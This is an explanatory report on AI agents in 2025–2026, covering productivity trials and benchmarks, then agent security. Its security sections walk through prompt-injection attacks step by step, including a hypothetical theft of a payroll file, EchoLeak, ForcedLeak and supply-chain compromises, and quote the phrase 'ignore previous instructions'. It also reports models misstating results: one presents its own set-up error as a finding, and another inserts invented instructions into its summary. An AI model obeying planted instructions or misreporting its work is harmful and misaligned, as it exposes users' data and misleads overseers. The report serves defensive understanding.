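Benchmarks test an agent working alone, but most programmers in 2025 worked alongside one. To find out whether this saved time, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR ran a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their open-source projects for an average of about five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most developers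 used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. The tasks instead took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterward, the developers still believed AI had made them 20% faster.

This is compatible with METR's rising time horizons, which also came from programming tasks, because the horizon compares an agent with someone new to a project, while the trial compared developers with and without AI on code they knew extremely well. How well a person knows the code can determine whether an agent saves them time. Suppose that a newcomer and an expert use the same agent, that giving it a task and checking its work takes either of them 35 minutes, and that half the time the result is useless and the person has to do the whole task anyway. A newcomer who would need 120 minutes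 alone takes an average of 35 + ½ × 120 = 95 minutes with the agent, or 21% less time. An expert who would need only 60 minutes alone takes an average of 35 + ½ × 60 = 65 minutes, or 8% more time.

METR's benchmark counts a task as done when the code passes automatic tests, but maintainers of large projects also care about documentation and readable code. In a separate METR study of 18 real tasks, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of its solutions was usable without further work.

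The trial covered a small group of experts using tools from the first half of 2025, so it doesn't show that agents slowed programmers in general. METR began a larger follow-up that August and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

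METR thought the follow-up probably underestimated the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they wouldn't want to do without it. AI may well have helped most on those tasks.

A newer design avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-times speed-up, which is large for two models released in the same year. However, the pilot didn't test how either group would have done without AI, and it covered a single task whose result is easy to measure.

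### How many companies used agents

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people at companies in 105 countries in June and July 2025 for *The state of AI in 2025*. Of these, 62% said their organisation was at least experimenting with agents, including 23% who said it was scaling up an agent somewhere in the business. Scaling was usually confined to one or two departments, and no more than 10% of respondents reported it in any given business function.

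The 62% figure shows that curiosity about agents was widespread, while the 23% figure is closer to a measure of use, though even that depends on respondents' own idea of what an agent is. McKinsey also asked about AI of all kinds, and only 39% of respondents said it had any effect on their company's operating profit. Even those reports may be wrong, since the developer trial showed that people who use AI can misjudge whether it is helping them. More recent evidence on adoption is less precise, but Gartner's 2026 assessment that most deployments were still narrow suggests that many companies had not moved far beyond the stage McKinsey's survey recorded.

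### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks (the count in Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graders used the standards that Epoch applies to its staff. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

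That doesn't mean 65% of the work was done. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they would have rejected or sent back every one of these submissions if an employee had handed it in. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Someone who didn't check the set-up could have published that mistake.

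Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models, however, matched a contractor's work at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

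METR found a similar weakness when it added tasks that call for judgement to its time-horizon work in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the update. One task was to design a new test for AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models are improving on such tasks too. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

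Epoch is a small organisation with unusual work. It had also removed one task from the test because AI had become too good at it. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch now partly automates that step. The test results therefore describe the parts of the job that AI hadn't yet taken over.

### Which claims were true in 2025

Willison's "yes" for coding holds up for 2025. By November the best model succeeded half the time on programming tasks that take a person nearly five hours. METR's trial doesn't contradict this, because it ended in June, before the year's strongest coding models came out. It does weaken the evidence from users' own impressions, including Willison's and those of the companies that told Kell how well their agents were doing. Karpathy's remark that coding agents began working in December fits METR's numbers reasonably well, because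 the length of task a model could complete half the time more than doubled between GPT-5 in August and Opus 4.5 in late November.

Weil's forecast that ChatGPT would fill out forms and make reservations was partly right, in that a product existed that could sometimes do these tasks. On OSWorld, the model behind Operator failed more than 60% of the tasks at launch, and even the best agents of late 2025 failed about a third. Agents did not match the reliability of the people in the OSWorld comparison until 2026.

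The data from 2025 give little support to the more ambitious half of Altman's prediction, that agents would noticeably change how much companies produce. An agent that could satisfy the client on only six of 240 freelance projects was of little use as a coworker, and few companies had used agents widely enough to change their output. Newport was therefore right that skill at programming hadn't carried over to most other work by the end of 2025. But he was too pessimistic about computer use, which was already improving quickly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index also rose about sixfold in the months after its release.

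In November 2026, agents still could not meet Karpathy's standard of doing an employee's job on Epoch's tasks. It is much harder to say whether that will take a decade. Benchmark scores have improved faster than that estimate might suggest, but the benchmarks mostly cover work with clear instructions and checkable results. Progress on other work has been slower and harder to measure.

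## How tool access changes what can go wrong

An agent can do harm without a person acting on its words. Staufer and colleagues contrast a chatbot that writes malicious code, which a user still has to run, with an agent that hacks a website directly. The better agents get at long tasks, the more they can do before anyone looks at the result. Tools also allow a stranger's email to set off actions in the reader's own accounts, when before it could only mislead the reader.

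### Three sources of harm

The *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report OpenAI released with its browser agent, traces harm to three sources: a website that attacks the agent, a model that makes a mistake, and a user who asks for something harmful. Other agents face the same dangers, though the attack may come from an email, a document or a tool instead of a website.

Before adding any safeguards, OpenAI gave the model 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email, and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: the model sent an email to the wrong person, ordered the wrong food, twice removed labels from emails in bulk, and put the wrong date on a reminder to take medication.

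An agent can also do harm by pursuing its goal too literally. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies imagine an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require restarts. They also describe a malicious insider who asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". Because the agent has write access for both tasks, it installs the patch and deletes records that investigators might need. Companies train agents to refuse some harmful requests, and Operator refused 97% of the illicit tasks in OpenAI's own tests.

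Each source of harm needs its own remedy. Training a model to refuse criminal requests won't stop it from putting the wrong date on a reminder, and making an agent more capable also makes it more useful to a hijacker. Yet harm from different sources can look the same. If an agent emails a company's payroll file to an outside address, a stranger may have planted the instruction, the agent may have picked the wrong contact, or an employee may have asked the agent to send it.

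### How a hostile email becomes an action

Suppose Dana, the office manager from the calendar example, lets the agent search, summarise and send email. Dana then asks it to summarise the unread messages.

1. The harness assembles the context: the developer's instructions, Dana's request and the descriptions of the email tools.
2. The model writes `read_unread()`. The harness fetches six messages and adds them to the context. One is from a stranger. Below a dull sales pitch, it has a paragraph addressed to the assistant, which says that Dana wants the latest payroll file sent to an outside accountant and that the summary should leave this out.
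3. The model treats the paragraph as a request and writes `search_mail("payroll")`.
4. The harness checks its permissions. The agent may search Dana's email, so the search runs and the file turns up.
5. The model writes a call to send the file to the stranger's address. The agent may also send email, so the message goes out from Dana's account.
6. The model writes a tidy summary of the other five messages, and Dana reads it.

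The harness and the email server both worked as designed. The trouble began at step 3, when the model followed an instruction from the wrong person. A programmer can keep commands and data separate in a database, so that it never runs a customer's name as a command. A model has no such boundary, David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, including the stranger's paragraph.

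Developers label outside content and train models to give it less weight, but the labels don't work reliably. Willison describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that a passage's style can influence a model more than the label marking its source. Attacks that imitated a model's own reasoning succeeded 61% of the time on average. The success rate fell to 10% when the researchers reworded the attacks in ways a human reader would barely notice.

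If Dana had pasted the six messages into a chat assistant without tools, the stranger's paragraph could have spoiled the summary, but the payroll file would have stayed where it was. Some chat products no longer offer that protection. Willison points out that the ordinary Claude chat app keeps memories of past conversations and can open web pages, which is enough for an attacker to steal data.

### Removing each part of the lethal trifecta

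The attack worked because Dana's assistant had access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies this combination as dangerous. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, because the attacker then has no private data to steal, no way to give the assistant instructions, or no way to get the data out.

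If the assistant handled only a public enquiries inbox and couldn't open Dana's other email or files, the stranger's paragraph would still reach the model. It might still trigger a search, but the search would find no payroll file. The attacker could still use the assistant's ability to send email to send scams from the company's address.

If the assistant reads only messages from approved senders, the stranger can't send it instructions directly. This restriction blocks the stranger most completely, but it also stops the assistant from reading messages from Dana's new customers, who write from unknown addresses. It fails if an approved sender forwards the stranger's message or if the stranger takes over an approved sender's account.

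Dana could instead let the assistant write drafts but not send them. The model may still follow the stranger's instructions, find the payroll file and attach it to a draft, but the draft stays in Dana's mailbox. Willison thinks the way out is generally the easiest part to remove. But email is only one way out. A web request, an image loaded from the attacker's server or a link that Dana clicks can carry stolen data in the web address. Willison recounts one attack in which Claude gave away a user's name one letter at a time by following a series of links.

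The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). An attacker who can't get anything out of the mailbox might still get the assistant to delete a contract. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore widens the third part to include changing anything as well as communicating. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues ran a public hacking competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). In one scenario, a fake marketing email gets an assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user misses the deadline, but no data leaves the mailbox, so only the wider version covers this attack. Even that version doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, as Meta warns.

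### Acting with someone else's authority

The email server accepted the stranger's request because it arrived with Dana's authority. Security engineers call a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 account of an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

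Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory, where the company also kept its billing records. The compiler let users name a file for its debugging output, and one user gave it the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

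Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their authority separate. His solution was to give the program a separate token, called a capability, for each file. The token identifies the file and grants permission to write to it. The compiler would use its own token to write the statistics and one from the user to write the debugging output. Because the user had no token for the billing file, the compiler could not write the debugging output there.

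That fix works because programmers can specify whose authority a compiler uses at each point in its code. They can't do this inside a language model, which David C calls "inherently confusable". David C therefore advises developers to assume that a successful prompt injection could be as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. The post also recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, Dana's assistant would lose access to the payroll file after reading the stranger's email, because a stranger has no right to open it.

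The worst possible outcome depends on what an agent's tools can reach, and organisations often allow more access than the agent needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mention a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs, would forbid both. An attacker can also keep using access that the organisation has withdrawn if the system checks an agent's permissions only at start-up.

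### Other ways in: tool descriptions, add-ons, memory and other agents

An attacker can put instructions in a tool's description instead of in an email to Dana. A calendar tool's description, for example, could include an instruction to copy every appointment to an outside "backup" address. Attackers can also publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a legitimate tool's, which security agencies call squatting.

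Tools that are safe on their own can be dangerous together. Willison objects that MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources. Dana might install one that reads private files, another that fetches web pages and a third that posts messages. Together they complete the trifecta, and no single supplier can fix this because Dana chose the combination.

A tool can also become dangerous after installation if an attacker compromises its supplier or one of its components. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, contracts and email. In their example, an attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all of that access and can approve payments.

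Such attacks may contain nothing that a well-trained model would refuse. Willison imagines a software package with instructions for a coding agent to download some files before running the tests. Programmers follow instructions like this every day, but here the program that downloads the files also steals all the data it can reach.

Memory lets an attack outlast the conversation in which it started. Many agents save notes, which the harness adds to the context of later sessions. Suppose the stranger's email leads Dana's assistant to note that a supplier has new bank details. Dana deletes the email, but a month later the note appears in the context beside Dana's own preferences, and the assistant puts the attacker's account number on a payment form. Attacks can also persist in documents. Willison reports that Håkon Måløy found that hidden text in a Word file could make Microsoft's Copilot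 copy that text into new documents.

Agents can also corrupt their own saved text without an attacker. When they run out of context, they often write a summary and continue from it. OpenAI found a model in training adding invented instructions to its summary, including that it did "not answer to corporations or governments". OpenAI saw no effect on the model's behaviour in that run, but the case shows that an agent's own notes may not be safe for a harness to reuse.

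When several agents work together, the output of one becomes the input of another. If a purchasing agent accepts whatever a research agent reports, an attacker who hijacks the research agent can influence purchases without access to the purchasing agent. Even without an attacker, a price invented by the research agent can be passed to the purchasing agent in the same way.

### Small failure rates over many steps and attempts

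Even an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time often fails at long tasks. If its errors are independent and it can't recover from them, its chance of completing a 50-step task is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

or about 61%. By 69 steps the chance has fallen below half, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates.

The errors may not be independent, though. If each of the 50 steps has a 1% chance of error, the chance of success could be anywhere from 50%, if no run has more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that errors are positively correlated and concludes that long tasks are therefore exponentially more likely to fail than the simple formula predicts. Correlation alone can't cause that, because the failure rate can't exceed 50% unless the steps themselves become less reliable.

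*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that agents' average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after a first error. In four experiments with two openly available models, Zhao (*Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 2026) found that when a task asked for twice as many steps, accuracy was lower even on the early steps that the short and long versions shared. A model's reliability on a short task may therefore overstate its reliability on the same steps within a longer one.

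Researchers have tried to infer from METR's time-horizon data how an agent's chance of failing changes during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. In 2026 Ord concluded that the failure rate probably declines during a task. Zhao shows that this can't be inferred from the data. Some tasks are harder for AI than others of the same length, and successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier ones. The failure rate can therefore seem to decline even if it is constant or rising within every task.

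For an attacker the arithmetic is much kinder, because one success is enough. If each attack works 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or more than 99%. This is why Willison says that "99% is a failing grade" in application security. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.5%, 500 independent attempts would still succeed at least once about 92% of the time. Real attackers would probably do worse per attempt, since the contestants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

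Attack attempts aren't independent. Attackers made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 but broke it in only 13 of the 37 scored scenarios. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success and contestants had spread their efforts evenly, they would have broken it in about 30. Many attempts against the same agent may therefore have almost no chance of succeeding, however often the attacker tries.

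But an attacker who finds a method that works can reuse it. One group of nearly identical attacks, which presented the exchange as a simulation, succeeded in 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios and against nine models. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. The average success rate can be misleading, as an earlier competition shows. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) records over 62,000 successes in about 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. At that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 30% of the time. With a selected set of the competition's attacks, the success rate after ten attempts was close to 100% for most models.

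Repeated attempts can also make an agent more suspicious. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, invited the public to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and trick it into revealing a secret. About 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders all failed. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would be below about 0.075% with 95% confidence. However, around the 500th email the assistant wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise, and it had already begun skipping messages that looked like attacks. Later senders were therefore testing an agent that expected attacks, whereas Dana's agent would not expect them on an ordinary morning.

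### Noticing and undoing the harm

How much of the damage Dana can undo depends partly on how soon someone notices it. The email server's log shows the payroll file being sent from Dana's account, so the email looks legitimate. When several agents share a task, the evidence may also be spread across separate logs. Many products keep a history of tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these histories too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed, 10 provided detailed traces of their actions and visible reasoning. Four of the 30 could run autonomously but had no documented way for anyone to stop them.

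| | Chat assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Dana, after reading the answer | The harness, using Dana's authority to run the model's tool calls |
| What it can reach | The text and files Dana supplies | Every account, file and system its tools can open |
| Whether Dana can undo the harm | Dana can ignore a bad answer before it does any | Dana can restore a calendar entry but can't take back a sent file |
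| What the logs show | The conversation, with Dana's own actions in other systems | Tool calls, if the product keeps them; other systems may attribute them to Dana |

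## Attacks on agents and attacks carried out with them

Researchers have hijacked many of the best-known agents, but public records contain few cases in which a criminal did the same to a real victim. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects 199 agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on a released product, and 76 of those used prompt injection. Another 72 incidents did harm outside any test. Only two of the 72 were prompt injections, and 62 had no attacker.

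A second catalogue, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), has more attacks on real victims. It contains 487 records going back to 2022, and in 44 of them an attack in the wild did real harm through something a generative AI system did. Much of the difference probably comes from the rules for inclusion. Wang and colleagues left out cases in which the agent's owner was malicious, whereas Kumar and colleagues have a category for misuse.

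### EchoLeak and ForcedLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. Copilot could read every email and file that its user could read. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, found that an outsider could get at this material by sending a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack:

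1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. Microsoft screened incoming text for prompt injections, but Aim Labs got past the screening by wording the instructions as an ordinary business request to the human reader.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and writes an answer that includes an image. The image's web address contains confidential details from the documents.
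4. The employee's software tries to load the image, and that request carries the details out. Microsoft allowed images only from approved addresses, but one of its own Teams services was on the list and would pass requests on to any website.

The employee would have seen a normal answer with what looked like a broken picture in it. Security researchers call this kind of attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email or follow a link, although they do have to ask Copilot something that brings up the email. Copilot had no tool for sending email, so someone quickly checking for the lethal trifecta might have concluded that it couldn't send data out.

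Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw privately in January, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public announcement on June 11. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. Kumar and colleagues classify it as a demonstration because no customer is known to have lost anything. Their label is more useful for judging how much harm attackers have done.

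The ForcedLeak vulnerability affected Salesforce's Agentforce, whose agents could read a company's customer records. Noma Security, which sells protection for AI systems, reported it to Salesforce on July 28, 2025. Many Salesforce customers have a website contact form that adds each submission to their database as a sales lead. Noma put instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked Agentforce about that lead, the agent also looked up other leads' email addresses and put them in the web address of an image, much as Copilot had.

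One domain on Salesforce's list of approved addresses had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5, according to The Hacker News (2025). Noma's researchers registered the domain and found the lead data in their server logs, as Willison recounts. Salesforce took back control of the domain and began blocking Agentforce from sending output to addresses outside a trusted list. Noma published its findings on September 25, the same date as Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025).

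Salesforce described the new restriction as protecting data "after a successful prompt injection". It limits where data can be sent but does not prevent the injection itself, and it works only if every service on the approved list is safe, which has been a problem for other companies' agents. When Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, launched in January 2026, it could connect only to approved domains. One was Anthropic's own, and the security company PromptArmor showed that an attacker could make the agent upload a user's files to the attacker's account there. The default list for Google's coding tool Antigravity included a public website that lets anyone record incoming web requests.

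### Other demonstrations, 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on agents using GitHub's MCP server, which connects them to a programmer's code repositories. Instructions in a public bug report led an agent to copy information from the user's private repositories into a public one. GitHub had no simple bug to patch, because the agent used only permissions the user had granted. Invariant advised developers to restrict an agent to one repository per session.

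That August, the browser maker Brave demonstrated an attack on Comet, a competing browser from Perplexity with a built-in agent. Hidden text in a Reddit comment made Comet reveal the user's email address and a one-time login code. Perplexity's first fix was incomplete. A year later, the security company Zenity attacked Comet through a calendar invitation and reached the user's local files, login details and password manager, CTech reports. Zenity also used an email to make Claude's browser agent extract Gmail data and share the user's Google Drive with the attacker. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* notes that this research did not confirm widespread exploitation.

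Four research teams published attacks on agents within about ten days in July 2026. Adversa AI lists their subjects as Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT's connectors (its links to a user's other accounts), memory poisoning and browser extensions. Constantin (2026) argues in *AI agent security* that all four show how attackers can exploit a model's mistakes once it has someone's email, calendar and memory and can act on them.

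The Claude for Chrome case fits that argument less well than it first appears, because the fault was in the ordinary software around the model. The extension lets Claude work in the user's browser and waits for a click before starting one of nine built-in tasks. Manifold Security found that another extension could fake the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. The model made no mistake, because Anthropic had written the task. The extension never checked that a person had clicked, so training the model to resist prompt injection would not have helped. Claude still asked the user for approval by default, but not if the user had turned on "Act without asking". Anthropic had limited which tasks other extensions could request in May, after an earlier flaw. On July 14 it still had no patch for this flaw, according to The Hacker News (2026).

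On July 8 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, published Friendly Fire, an attack on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A user asks the agent to review untrusted code, and a note in the code's documentation recommends a routine security check. Running the check starts a hidden program on the user's computer. openmatter reports in *Industry Updates* that a single version of the note worked on four models from Anthropic and OpenAI when the agents ran in autonomous mode. A week later, the researcher Ayush Paul got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer by following links that spelled them out letter by letter. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself, and it stopped Claude's web tool from following links in pages it had fetched.

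### Attacks on real victims

Most of the best-known attacks on agents' users came through the software supply chain. Because the attackers tampered with a program that people installed, they did not need to get a message to each victim's agent.

In July 2025 an attacker altered the public source code of Amazon Q, a coding assistant with nearly a million installations. The version Amazon released on July 17 contained a prompt instructing the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources, which the agent could reach through the terminal and the user's Amazon account. Amazon said the attack failed because of an error in the attacker's code and affected no customer's resources. It withdrew the version and cancelled the credentials that had let the attacker in.

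On August 26, 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, which stayed available for about five hours. The malicious code collected passwords and access keys from users' computers. It also looked for coding agents, including Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, and ran them with their permission checks off to search for more files worth stealing. It then posted the results publicly in the victims' own GitHub accounts. The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct credentials, and the attackers later used stolen credentials to make thousands of private repositories public. Nx and GitHub removed the malicious versions and the posted data, but victims had to replace every exposed key. The agents made the search more flexible, though the malicious code gathered many of the credentials without them.

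The postmark-mcp package let agents send email through a commercial service called Postmark, which had no part in making it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper on permissions for agents, notes that the package had 15 clean releases before the malicious code appeared. From September 2025, it sent its developer a hidden copy of every message that passed through it, while the agents using it did exactly what their users asked. Koi Security, which exposed the package, estimated that it could have copied thousands of emails a day, based on downloads and a guess about how many people were using it. Nobody has published a count of the emails actually taken. The developer deleted the package, but this did not protect people who had already installed it.

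The compromise of Cline, another coding agent, is more closely connected to prompt injection. In February 2026 the researcher Adnan Khan showed that instructions in the title of a bug report could hijack the agent that sorted Cline's incoming reports and open a path to the credentials Cline used to publish its software. About a week later, someone with a stolen publishing credential released a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. People downloaded this version about 4,000 times in eight hours before Cline replaced it and cancelled the credential. OpenClaw isn't malware, so the known harm was unwanted software on users' computers, but the attacker could have used the same access to install malware.

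OpenClaw users connect it to their messaging accounts and often give it access to their files and a terminal. Willison wrote in early 2026 that the two-month-old project had over 114,000 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks. Internet scans that winter found tens of thousands of installations that outsiders could reach, some without a password. Koi Security checked 2,857 add-ons in OpenClaw's public directory and found 341 malicious ones, most of which tried to get users to install a program that steals passwords. OpenClaw's developers began scanning uploads for malware. The exposed installations weren't necessarily broken into, and the number of people who lost data or money is unknown.

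### Claude Code as a tool for espionage and extortion

Attackers can also sign up for an agent and use it themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that in September it had caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code for espionage. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. The operators split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Claude could use network scanners and other hacking tools through MCP. It looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and informed the authorities.

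Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made four to six important decisions in each campaign. *aiAuthZ* repeats the percentage and calls the agents "hijacked", but by Anthropic's account the attackers were running the agents themselves. Defences against prompt injection would not have helped, because the harmful instructions came from the user.

Outside experts objected that Anthropic had published no technical evidence, such as network addresses or file signatures, that other defenders could use to check its account. Some also doubted that attackers could get so much more out of Claude than legitimate security researchers did, and pointed out that the attackers' tools were mostly standard. Anthropic admitted that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

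These objections cast more doubt on the percentage than on whether the campaign took place. Only Anthropic could see the group's sessions, so there is no independent figure to compare with its own. It is also unclear what an 80% share means. An agent that runs thousands of scans while a person picks the targets and decides which data to steal has done most of the steps, but the person's part may matter more to the result. The low number of break-ins suggests that the automation was better at saving labour than at getting into well-defended networks. However, agents have improved a great deal since September 2025, so their unreliability then is poor evidence of what a similar group could do now.

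Criminals have used Claude Code too. In August 2025 Anthropic described a campaign in which one operator used it to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. The amounts victims paid may be very different.

### Prompt injection in the wild

The public web already contains planted instructions, though most are crude and many aren't malicious. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Checking the matches by hand confirmed about 12,000 injections on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or roughly one host in 87,000. Searches using two other services brought the total to about 15,300.

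Website owners had planted about 80% of the injections in the archive themselves. Many wanted to stop AI systems from copying their content or to detect bots, and a smaller group wanted models to praise a product or a person. The most common template asked the model to return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues also tested injections on 13 models that were summarising web pages. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. The rate fell to about 1% or less when the page kept its original structure, which helps a model identify the main content.

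Google scanned several editions of the same archive and found a similar mixture of pranks, attempts to manipulate search results, and a few instructions to steal data or delete files. It saw little sign that attackers had adopted the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025. But malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute number, so the rise could represent a handful of pages or many.

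Both scans relied on known phrases, so they would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which avoided those phrases to get past Microsoft's screening. They also could not search private email. The low counts are good evidence that crude injections are rare on the open web, but much weaker evidence that careful attacks on a chosen company are rare.

Attacks with a clearer criminal purpose appeared later in 2026. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises two campaigns that the security company Zscaler described in July. One used a fake documentation page to persuade coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The other tried to pass off a copy of a cryptocurrency service as the real site. Zscaler ran its own agent on the first site with 26 different models, and four made the payment. Two models rated the second site as legitimate,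 but none did when Zscaler also gave them the genuine site for comparison. The tests show that the payment scam could work, but not whether any real user's agent paid.

In October another security company, Barracuda, reported phishing emails aimed at a person and an AI assistant at once. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, explains that the visible part contained an ordinary malicious attachment. If the recipient ignored it, hidden text could lead the assistant to describe the email as urgent in its inbox summary. This can work even if the assistant can't send or delete anything, because the person does the damage by opening the attachment. Barracuda did not report how many people received the emails or fell for them.

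### Have attackers stolen millions?

In September 2025 Willison told *The Economist* that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of" prompt injection. He expected an expensive incident eventually, and worried that people might not take the danger seriously until it happened.

None of the prompt injection cases above involves a confirmed theft on that scale. At $3 a payment, the fake documentation page would have needed more than 333,000 successful payments to bring in a million dollars. Wang and colleagues include an agent's $441,000 cryptocurrency transfer, but an amount in the wrong unit caused it, and no attacker was involved. Criminals may have caused large losses with the keys stolen in the Nx attack, but nobody has added those losses up. The attackers got in through a compromised package, so the losses wouldn't contradict Willison's remark anyway. In August 2026 he was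 still waiting for the disaster he had predicted for coding agents that year, and wrote that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong".

*aiAuthZ* cites a 2026 survey in which 88% of organisations reported a confirmed or suspected security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. A suspected incident could be a blocked attack, an employee's mistake or a false alarm, so this figure can't be compared with a count of thefts.

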